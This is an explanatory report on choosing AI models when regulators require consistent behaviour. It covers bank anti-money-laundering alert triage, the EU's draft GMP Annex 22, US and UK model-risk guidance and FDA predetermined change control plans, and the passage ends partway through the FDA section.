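# Predictability versus capability: choosing AI models when regulators demand consistent behavior

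## What consistent behavior means and what a deployer can choose

Banks, hospitals and other regulated organizations use AI models in decisions that a regulator may later examine. The strongest models usually run on their developers' computers, and the developers update and eventually withdraw them. An organization can get more predictable behavior by running its own copy of a model, which it can keep unchanged and test whenever it likes, but such a model is often weaker.

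Suppose a US bank's monitoring software raises an alert about a restaurant owner who made nine cash deposits of between $9,000 and $9,800 in one month. The deposits may be the restaurant's ordinary takings, or they may be structuring, which means splitting up cash to avoid the report that a bank must file when a customer moves more than $10,000 of it in a day. An AI model processes the alert, the customer's file and the recent transactions, and marks the alert for closing. Eighteen months later, an examiner picks this alert out of a sample and asks the bank to reproduce and justify the decision.

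This bank is invented, but a real one in Omaha uses AI for the same kind of work. It credits AI agents (models that carry out several steps of a task by themselves) with halving the time its staff need to research such alerts, according to *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026).

The restaurant alert requires a judgment about the customer's intent. Under *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued jointly with the banking agencies, deposits near the threshold do not by themselves oblige a bank to report a customer. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid the cash report.

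Examiners use a common manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Under the procedures in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act), an examiner traces an alert through the bank's whole process, samples decisions on whether to report, and checks that they are reasonable and supported by adequate documents. None of the 25 steps involves rerunning a model. FFIEC calls the decision to report "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on the bank's process more than on single decisions.

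A bank that files a report must keep the supporting records for five years. It may have few records of an alert that it closes, because FinCEN and the banking agencies do not require a bank to document a decision not to report. The examiner in the example may therefore be asking for more than the bank had to keep. If the bank kept only a one-line note, rerunning the model is the most obvious way left to show how it reached the decision.

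### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, puts a token at roughly four characters of English. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training produced. A computer uses these weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

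A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. Above zero, it picks at random, favoring more probable tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose that after the words "The deposits look", the probability of "ordinary" is 0.51 and that of "structured" is 0.49. Random picking would choose each word about half the time, and because every later token depends on the earlier ones, the resulting explanations would support opposite conclusions. Greedy decoding picks "ordinary" every time if the calculation comes out exactly the same, but small numerical differences on shared servers can prevent that.

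A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. The bank sends the alert over a network and gets text back, but never holds the weights. A self-hosted model runs on computers the bank controls, using its own copy of the weights. Unless the bank trains its own model, that usually means an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and keep.

### Four meanings of "consistent", and correctness

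The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) defines consistency broadly as using language similarly in similar settings or avoiding contradictions. That definition is too broad for the examiner's request. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) separates answers that vary by chance from answers that vary with the wording of the question, but an audit requires still finer distinctions.

The strictest meaning is identical output, the same text character for character. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured it by counting the fewest single-character edits (ED) that turn one output, s₁, into another, s₂, and dividing by the length of the longer one:

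d = ED(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

The two authors, who work at IBM, counted two outputs as identical only when d was zero. They write that regulators demand this, but that is their own interpretation. The phrase they quote from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, is "consistent and traceable decision-making", and two differently worded accounts of one decision could satisfy it. A program can also pass the test with any amount of error, for example by closing every alert.

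In a looser sense, a model is consistent if it reaches the same decision in different words. Two reruns of the restaurant alert might both end in "close", one because the deposits match the restaurant's takings and the other because such volumes of cash are normal in the trade. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measured the stability of meaning in answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu. The researchers asked each question 30 times, compared every pair of answers for meaning and averaged the similarities on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an average suits explanations better than decisions, because it can stay high when one decision differs. Thirty answers make 435 pairs, and if one run escalated the alert, only 29 pairs would disagree. If those pairs scored zero and all others one, the average would still be 0.93.

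Consistency can also mean treating similar cases the same way. Another restaurant with the same deposits should get the same result, and so should this one if an employee had described it differently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning. They ran 13 models under deterministic decoding, so random sampling could not explain any difference in the answers. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but up to 23% of questions were marked differently after rewording, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting answers. A model can therefore give the same answer every time it sees the same wording and still give two similar customers different results.

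Those 13 models were GPT-4.1 and older or smaller ones, so the rates are out of date, but the gap persists. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on groups of four closely related easy questions. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their chance of getting all four questions right on four tries each, or 16 answers, averaged 85.8%. If mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time, so the mistakes evidently cluster on particular questions. A bank can look for similar weak spots by rerunning and rewording its own past alerts.

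Simple rules are good at treating similar customers alike, but they can miss suspicious activity. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags a customer only when their cash for the day exceeds $10,000. This filter treats every customer alike and gives the same result on every rerun, but it misses deposits just under the threshold, a common form of structuring.

A fourth meaning is behavior that stays unchanged over months. A model with the same weights, settings and inputs has the same probability of closing the restaurant alert in month 18 as in month 1. At a temperature above zero, one run may close the alert and the next escalate it, so behavior can be stable over time without every output being identical. The provider of a hosted model can replace it without any action by the customer, so a bank that reruns an old alert may still get an answer, but from a different model. Kelly and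 colleagues, who work at Google, used Gemini 3.5 Flash in the summer of 2026 to screen questions for their test. Before they began the evaluation, Google had deprecated that model and was routing its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results.

Correctness is separate from all four meanings of consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task several times and recorded p, the share of runs that succeeded. They scored the consistency of the outcome as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in 80% of runs on every task scores 0.36. A bank that chose by this score alone would prefer a model that is always wrong to one that is usually right, so the paper treats reliability as a separate measure from accuracy.

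A model can also make the correct decision without documenting it well. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) describes how Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks, tested 14 models on 79 anti-money-laundering (AML) cases. The models' decisions matched those of human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts both matched and produced a record that met the standard for a defensible file. In the other 37% of attempts that matched, the record was not what an examiner would want. An exact rerun would reproduce the poor record along with the decision.

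To justify a decision, a bank needs a system that lets someone see what went in and test how the output responds when the input changes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes one such test, the counterfactual check, in which the researchers altered a case slightly and checked whether the recommendation and its stated reasons changed coherently. For the restaurant alert, a bank might change the customer to a dental practice that takes little cash and see whether the model still recommends closing the alert. The system in the paper also had to cite its evidence. Although it scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations, its escalation decisions scored 0.62 on a measure that falls with missed cases and false alarms.

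### What can change between two runs

The weights are only one of the things that determine an answer. Control over the rest depends partly on where the model runs.

| What can change | Who controls it with a hosted model | Who controls it with a self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider; the bank can often name a dated version for as long as the provider serves it | The bank |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider | The bank |
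| Sampling settings, such as temperature | The bank, within the options that the provider offers | The bank |
| Provider's instructions and filters, which can add text to a request or block an answer | The provider | No outside provider; the bank may add its own |
| Retrieved documents, such as the customer's file and the bank's policies | Usually the bank | The bank |
| Tools, such as a search of a sanctions list | Whoever runs the tool: the bank, the provider or another supplier | The bank or another supplier |

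Providers offer partial help with the parts they control. OpenAI lets customers set a seed, a number that makes the software repeat the same random draws, and describes the resulting outputs as "(mostly) deterministic". Each answer also comes with a code that, according to OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. Customers can use the code to detect a change, but not to restore the old combination. Microsoft warns in *reproducible output* that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the code are the same.

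Even with self-hosting, the retrieved documents and the tools can change, and decisions about alerts depend heavily on them. The system in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* draws on policy guidance, customer context, the alert's trigger and a map of related transactions. Eighteen months later, the restaurant has a longer history and the bank may have rewritten its policy. The order of the documents can also matter. In earlier runs, Khatchadourian and Franco found that greedy decoding was not enough to make outputs consistent, partly because the search step returned passages in a varying order, so they fixed the order. For every run they also logged the software versions, the settings, the version of the document collection, the passages used and a digest of the model (a short code that identifies the exact model file).

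A bank that still holds the model can use a log like that and a copy of the documents to attempt a replay, rerunning the recorded case under the stated conditions and comparing the result with the record. Without the log and documents, having kept the weights unchanged for eighteen months is not much use. A bank with a hosted model can save the same inputs and outputs. It may lose the ability to rerun the case, but it can still show the examiner what the model received and returned.

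### Frozen, narrow and self-hosted

A bank that wants predictability may ask for "a small model of our own that doesn't change". This request combines several choices. A frozen model has weights that do not change while it is in use. A narrow model is built or tuned for a single task, such as sorting alerts, and is usually much smaller than a general-purpose model. Self-hosting concerns only who holds the weights and runs the computers.

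The models that Khatchadourian and Franco tested show that being small, narrow, frozen and self-hosted are separate properties. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. A bank with enough hardware could keep an unchanged copy on its own machines for as long as it liked, which would make the model frozen and self-hosted but not narrow. Khatchadourian and Franco ran Qwen2.5, with about 7 billion parameters, on a local machine and Granite 3, with about 8 billion, in IBM's cloud. Both models are small, but they are general-purpose rather than narrow, and only Qwen2.5 was self-hosted. A narrow system need not be frozen, since FFIEC describes monitoring systems that adapt as they store more data on each customer. A dated version of a hosted model is frozen until its provider retires it, but it is not self-hosted.

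Freezing a model keeps its own behavior from changing. The bank initially gives up nothing by freezing, but it falls further behind each time a better model comes out. Self-hosting lets the bank decide how long the freeze lasts and how much testing to do, although it can choose only among models whose weights it can obtain. A narrow model reduces the range of inputs that testers have to cover, but it gives up general ability from the start.

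It is hard to establish whether regulation pushes deployers toward the weaker options. A bank may run a small model on its own machines because it is cheap or fast, or because customer data then stays in-house, and it might have done so even if no examiner were going to review its decisions. Regulation reduces capability only where the bank would have used a stronger model under different rules. In that case, it also matters whether the bank can reproduce and justify the restaurant decision any better than a bank that rented the stronger model and kept careful records.

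## Rules that admit only fixed, deterministic models

European medicines regulators have drafted Annex 22, an addition to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which sets standards for factories that make medicines. The annex would largely decide which AI models the manufacturers it covers choose. For uses that directly affect patients, products or records, the draft allows only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, and it explicitly excludes large language models.

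Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft Annex 22 with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The annex would matter outside Europe too, because exporters to the EU have to meet EU good manufacturing practice (GMP) standards wherever they operate, according to Drapeau (2026) in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. It was still a draft on November 4, 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

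### The scope, clause by clause

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers "critical applications", which are uses with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that rejects cracked tablets would be an example. The annex doesn't list critical uses, so each manufacturer must judge which impacts are direct. It applies only to models that learned their function from data. Ordinary programmed software stays under Annex 11, the guide's existing text on computerized systems.

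The annex allows only static models, which do not adapt during use by taking in new data. Models that learn continuously and automatically in use are outside its scope and "should not be used in critical GMP applications", so a manufacturer cannot treat "out of scope" as permission to use such a model under some other rule.

The glossary is stricter than the scope clause. It defines a static model as one whose parameters "have been finally set". Read literally, that would forbid later retraining. But the draft also requires manufacturers to evaluate any change to a model and decide whether to retest it, which would be pointless if the model could never change. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) reads "static" as unchanging unless someone deliberately retrains the model, which fits the draft as a whole better.

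The model must also be deterministic. The draft excludes any model that "might not provide identical outputs" when given identical inputs, and it calls such models probabilistic. This is an unusual use of "probabilistic". A classifier that outputs a 93% chance that a tablet is cracked is deterministic under the draft if it outputs 93% every time it processes the same image.

The words "might not" mean that a manufacturer must guarantee identical outputs, which reruns alone cannot do. If a model gives a different answer in 1% of runs, the chance that 299 reruns all agree is still 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The manufacturer would have to show from the design of the software and hardware that the calculation cannot vary.

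The guarantee of identical output also applies only to identical input. A camera practically never takes exactly the same picture of a tablet twice, so a deterministic classifier can accept a tablet on one pass and reject it on the next.

A separate sentence, which begins "Following the above", states that the annex does not apply to generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) or large language models, and that manufacturers should not use them in critical applications. Manufacturers may use them in non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs suit their purpose. The draft makes no such allowance for critical work, even if a person reviews every output.

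### What a manufacturer must show for an admitted model

A fixed, deterministic model must still pass extensive testing. The manufacturer must first describe the inputs the model will receive, including rare variations, and set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Drapeau, who has worked on testing in sterile manufacturing, observes that most organizations have never measured the error rate of the human process.

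The test data must include enough examples of every relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect. The draft gives no figure, but by the arithmetic above, a manufacturer could show with 95% confidence that a classifier catches at least 99% of cracked tablets by testing it on 299 of them, provided it catches every one. With four types of defect, the test would need 1,196 defective tablets, all with carefully checked labels. The draft discourages using generative AI to create extra test cases.

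None of these test data must have been used in any way to develop the model. If the manufacturer splits the test data from a larger pool, the developers must never have had access to them, and the system must log everyone who has access. An employee who might have seen the test data can work on training the same model only alongside a colleague who has not.

The manufacturer must record which input features contributed to a decision, and someone must review them before approving the test results. The draft suggests SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and LIME, which fits a simpler model around a single case. It also suggests heat maps, which might reveal that a classifier meant to detect cracked tablets is responding to a mark on the conveyor belt instead.

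Where applicable, the system must also log a confidence score for each prediction. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided".

Once the model is in operation, the manufacturer must keep it under change control and be able to detect unauthorized changes. The manufacturer must also monitor the model's performance and check whether the inputs still resemble those it was tested on. If the manufacturer tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's performance and keep records of the reviews.

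A case in Pharmaceutical Online shows why even a model that does not change needs monitoring. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, advised a manufacturer that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations from approved procedure. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When it did not find words such as "sterile", it rated the event low or medium risk, although some events should have been rated high. Staff approved every rating because each looked plausible, and the company found the pattern only when it compared several months of ratings by site.

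### Four systems under the draft

The table applies the wording of the draft to two versions of a tablet classifier and two versions of a language model.

| System | Fixed during use? | Identical outputs for identical inputs? | Critical use under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen image classifier for tablets | Yes | Yes, if the hardware and software repeat the calculation exactly | Allowed after testing |
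| The same classifier, retrained every night | Only between retrainings | Only within one night's version | Excluded if updates take effect automatically |
| Language model at temperature zero | Yes, if the weights stay the same | Not guaranteed | Excluded |
| Language model made fully deterministic | Yes, if the weights stay the same | Yes | Excluded by name |

The drafters evidently had models like the frozen classifier in mind, but even for these models the rule is ambiguous because it does not define "output". If small numerical differences change the logged confidence score from 0.9312 to 0.9311 and the tablet is rejected either way, it is unclear whether the output has changed.

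Nightly retraining is harder to classify. A manufacturer could argue that it never uses a learning model, because each version is frozen while it inspects tablets. But if new versions go live automatically, the system as a whole adapts to new data during use, as the clause on dynamic models describes. If the manufacturer instead treated every version as a documented change, it would have to evaluate 365 changes a year and fully justify each decision not to retest.

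A language model at temperature zero can still give different outputs for the same input when it runs on a shared server. Engineers can remove this variation by making each calculation independent of the other requests on the server. If its weights are also frozen, the model passes the tests for both static and deterministic models, but the draft still excludes it.

The safer reading of the draft is that language models are excluded from critical work even if a manufacturer makes them deterministic. The sentence that excludes them contains no exception, and the industry federation IFPMA (2026) lists generative AI as an excluded category alongside dynamic and probabilistic AI. A manufacturer could argue from the words "Following the above" that the exclusion merely follows from the ban on probabilistic outputs, and so should not apply to a language model whose outputs are not probabilistic.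 EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's page on a 2026 workshop, lends this argument some support, since it gives language models as examples of dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models.

### What the exclusion protects against

The drafters do not give their reasons in the annex. The requirements for fixed weights and identical outputs are clearly meant to keep test results relevant. Drapeau describes validation as a claim about continuity, in which earlier evidence still counts because the current system is sufficiently connected to the one that was tested. A frozen, deterministic language model would satisfy that concern, so there must be another reason for the exclusion.

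In an article on the Danish Medicines Agency's views, ISPE says that language models tend to state false information confidently and that their training leads them to answer even when they lack the information. These reasons may be close to the drafters' own, since the drafting group's rapporteur comes from the Danish agency, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). Determinism addresses neither problem, since a deterministic model that outputs a made-up test result will output the same one on every rerun.

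Drapeau adds that four of the draft's requirements are hard to apply to language models. How hard each is to apply depends on how the manufacturer obtains and uses the model.

He objects that a manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from a training set it cannot inspect. He calls the independence of test data "unprovable", but that overstates the problem, because the draft lets manufacturers collect test data after training has finished. A manufacturer that holds a dated copy of the model could test it on reports written after the weights were frozen, which cannot have been in the training data.

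Change control is also a difficulty mainly with hosted models, because a manufacturer that runs its own copy decides when it changes.

The usefulness of confidence scores depends on the task. The token probabilities behind a generated paragraph do not measure whether the paragraph is true. But if the model only chooses between "minor", "major" and "critical", the manufacturer can compare the model's probabilities with its error rate on labeled cases, much as it would for an image classifier.

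Explanation is the hardest of the four to solve. A language model can write a plausible reason for its answer, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Techniques such as SHAP and LIME are also harder to interpret when the input and output are both long documents.

These difficulties are greatest when a model writes free text, because nobody can list all its possible outputs in advance or score them as simply as "accept" and "reject". The case for exclusion is therefore strong for a model that writes manufacturing instructions and much weaker for one that can only choose among three labels, but the draft applies the same rule to both.

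A practical advantage of a blanket exclusion is that an inspector can tell fairly quickly whether a system uses a language model, whereas judging a manufacturer's evidence about safeguards takes time and expertise. The advantage is smaller because the glossary does not define "generative AI" or "large language model".

### The manufacturers' case against it

Manufacturers want the rule to depend on the risk of a use instead of the type of model. ISPE's *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* says that the draft may not reflect a true risk-based framework and appears to sort AI applications into two classes. It cites ICH Q9, the international guideline on managing risks to the quality of medicines. The complaint is only partly fair, because the draft does separate critical from non-critical uses. For critical uses, though, the draft excludes language models regardless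 of the evidence. A language model that made fewer errors than the staff it replaced would meet the draft's performance standard and still be excluded.

Drapeau also argues that medicines manufacturers already control processes that vary. A test of a drug's potency on living cells does not give exactly the same result every time, so laboratories set acceptable limits and monitor the results. People vary too, so manufacturers train them, check their performance and make a named person accountable. He thinks manufacturers should qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess when any of these changes.

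This is a good argument against requiring identical outputs, but it relies heavily on the human reviewer. In Bhandari's case, reviewers approved one plausible rating after another and missed the pattern. Drapeau accepts that reviewers may trust a machine too readily and that they see only a finished answer, without a reliable record of how the model produced it. He suggests testing whether reviewers can catch specific faults, such as an invented reference, under realistic time pressure.

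He also cites an April 2026 warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The case supports strict rules on review, but it does not show whether a proper review would have been enough.

### The consultation and the 2026 workshop

The consultation ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), and the agency later said the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. The number of comments is a poor measure of that support because the European Commission had encouraged organizations to collect and submit their members' comments, and many comments dealt with other parts of the draft, such as training data and bias.

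At a meeting with EMA on February 4, 2026, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they currently had no position on these points.

By May they were openly considering a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026) in the interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafting group would have to decide whether the text could shift its focus from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models to a model's impact and how to reduce its risks.

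EMA then held a workshop on guardrails, controls meant to prevent or catch a model's bad outputs. It asked experts how reliably guardrails can stop invented data, and what happens to them when the model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". If the experts identified such decisions, the final annex could keep a ban on language models for those and allow them in other critical uses.

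Speakers from industry associations led all six topics on the draft agenda for the June 30 open session. They know the factories well, but their associations had also been pressing for a looser rule, so their evidence needs independent checking. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on July 1.

The workshop's outcome is not yet public. EMA said it expected a report, but the event page has only an agenda. The annex has also been delayed. In February EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on June 16, put publication in early 2027. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors still planned to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the regulators are reconsidering the exclusion, although he acknowledges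 that EMA has not said so.

### Where aviation draws the line

Aviation authorities also distinguish models that are fixed before use from models that learn in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Authorities approve a particular aircraft system design, and a model that kept learning would gradually change that design.

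This distinction corresponds to Annex 22's requirement for static models. The European aviation paper also asks developers to show that a trained model is stable, meaning that a small change in the input does not cause a large change in the output. For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, stability matters more than identical outputs for identical images, because the camera rarely records the same image twice. Annex 22 has no separate requirement for stability, so a manufacturer would have to look for instability when testing the model on common and rare variations.

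## Rules that allow models to change under documented control

Bank supervisors in the United States and Britain, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU's AI Act all let firms change their models if they test the changes and keep records. None has a general requirement that a model give identical outputs for identical inputs. The AI Act and the statutes behind medical device approval are legally binding, while most of what bank supervisors have published on models is guidance. In 2026 US bank supervisors loosened their guidance and excluded language models from it.

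### What US banks had to show from 2011

For fifteen years, US banks organized their controls around SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together. The remedy was to require independent checks of models.

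Under SR 11-7, people independent of a model's developers and users were to validate it by checking whether its design made sense, monitoring it in use and comparing its outputs with what later happened. Suppose a bank used a statistical model to score money-laundering alerts from 0 to 100 and closed those below 20. A validator would examine the choice of inputs, track the share of alerts closed each month, and have investigators review a sample of closed alerts to see how many the bank should have escalated.

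The bank was also to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. SR 11-7 called for controls on the model's code so that only approved people could alter it and "all changes are logged and can be audited". A bank could meet this standard with a model that changed every month, provided it kept a history of the versions.

Banks were to apply the same principles to models they bought. They were to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had developed and tested the model, monitor the results on their own customers, and have a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model. A vendor retiring a hosted model is a recent form of that risk.

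SR 11-7 was guidance without the force of law, but banks treated it as more than advice. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, the guidance led banks to invest heavily in validation cycles and documentation, and some complained that it was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. American Banker reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that determines which agency documents must go to Congress for possible rejection. Being a rule under that Act does not make a document binding on banks, but the conclusion fits the way banks behaved.

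### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the shorter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026; SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

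The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many complex models. Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, a figure that came from the FDIC when it adopted SR 11-7 in 2017. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) finds no threshold in the text of SR 11-7 itself.

Validation, monitoring and documentation remain, but in a looser form. A bank would generally validate a model before using it, but if it has an urgent business need, it can start earlier as long as it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The quality of validation now depends on the rigor of the review rather than the reviewers' position in the organization. Orrick notes that the agencies also dropped the detailed discussion of verifying computer code.

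SR 26-2's test is whether a model performs as expected, and it contains nothing about identical outputs. Validation is meant to inform judgments about "acceptable performance ranges", which allow for some variation. How often a bank should validate a model depends partly on how frequent and extensive its changes are, so the agencies evidently assume that models will change.

Under the text, a bank can also use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models when a model is hard to explain from theory. This makes it easier to justify a complex statistical model, but not a language model, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's general risk management should determine the controls for these systems.

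A bank could monitor the restaurant's cash deposits with a fixed rule that flags any customer with more than five deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in a month. This rule is not a "model" under SR 26-2, because the definition excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A statistical score used for the same alert is a model. A language model that reads the file and recommends closing the alert is generative AI, which the guidance does not cover. The guidance therefore excludes both the simplest and the most capable of these systems, but a bank using the fixed rule has much less to explain.

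The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model guidance applied to banks' monitoring for money laundering, as OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records. According to Orrick, that statement had addressed duplicate testing and flexibility for rapid updates, and the agencies did not replace it. Statistical models for detecting suspicious activity now come under the general guidance.

### What examiners may ask about language models

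In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon publish a request for information about model risk, particularly banks' use of AI, including language models and agents. The request had apparently not appeared by early December, since OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, does not list it.

The OCC published a framework for its own examiners on November 4, according to the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order, and does not mean that the systems exceed human ability. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It creates no new requirements for banks, but it gives them an idea of what an examiner might ask.

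The framework ties the strength of controls more to the harm a failure could cause than to technical sophistication. In an example from OCC (2026), a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. On this view, choosing a simpler model does not reduce a bank's risk much if the bank lets that model act without review.

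Examiners are also told to expect outputs to vary. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that a bank may adapt its validation to a system's rate of change, its "non-determinism" and its reliance on continuously updated models. The bank may set its monitoring thresholds according to how much variation it expects, and should watch for both average performance and rare failures that could cause serious harm. For the restaurant alert, a bank could rerun a sample of old cases each month, set a limit on how often the decisions may disagree, and investigate when disagreements exceed that limit.

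Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may also document what the system is for, which data it can use and when a person must review its work. If a provider replaces a hosted model, that could well be a material change, and the bank would need to know about it. This is a reason to name a dated model version in each request, even where nobody requires it.

The OCC's framework covers only part of the banking system. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand,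 Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who described growing efforts by regulators to contain AI risks.

The rules for hosted models may change again. In September the agencies proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers, which would include AI providers. They have since extended the comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

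### The British alternative

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, kept the broad approach that the US agencies have moved away from. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

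A supervisory statement sets out what the PRA expects and is not a rule. But the PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Unlike the US agencies, it has not promised to refrain from criticizing banks that fall short.

SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so a language model that sorts alerts into "close" and "escalate" could well be covered. The PRA also anticipates models that recalibrate themselves in use, which would be impossible if weights had to be frozen. A bank that uses a vendor's model must satisfy itself that the validation meets the bank's standard for its own models, and must monitor the model's results in its own business.

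A British bank that wants to use a language model therefore faces stricter expectations than an American one, but also has a clearer idea of what evidence to collect. Independent validation is harder when the bank cannot examine the weights or training data. The bank can still test a hosted model on its own past cases and repeat those tests whenever the version changes.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

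The FDA began with a position close to that of the European medicines inspectors. In a 2019 discussion paper, it observed that the AI medical software it had cleared typically used "locked" algorithms. It defined a locked algorithm as one that "provides the same result each time the same input is applied" and does not change with use, which combines determinism with frozen weights.

Locking models simplified review but slowed improvement. A manufacturer generally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. A company that retrained its model every few months could spend much of the year applying for permission.

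In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan is part of the terms on which the manufacturer may sell the device.

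A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

A hypothetical product looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspected cases to the front of a radiologist's queue. Its manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners whose images differ from the model's training data, so it plans to retrain the model once a year on scans from the new machines. The product's purpose will stay the same.

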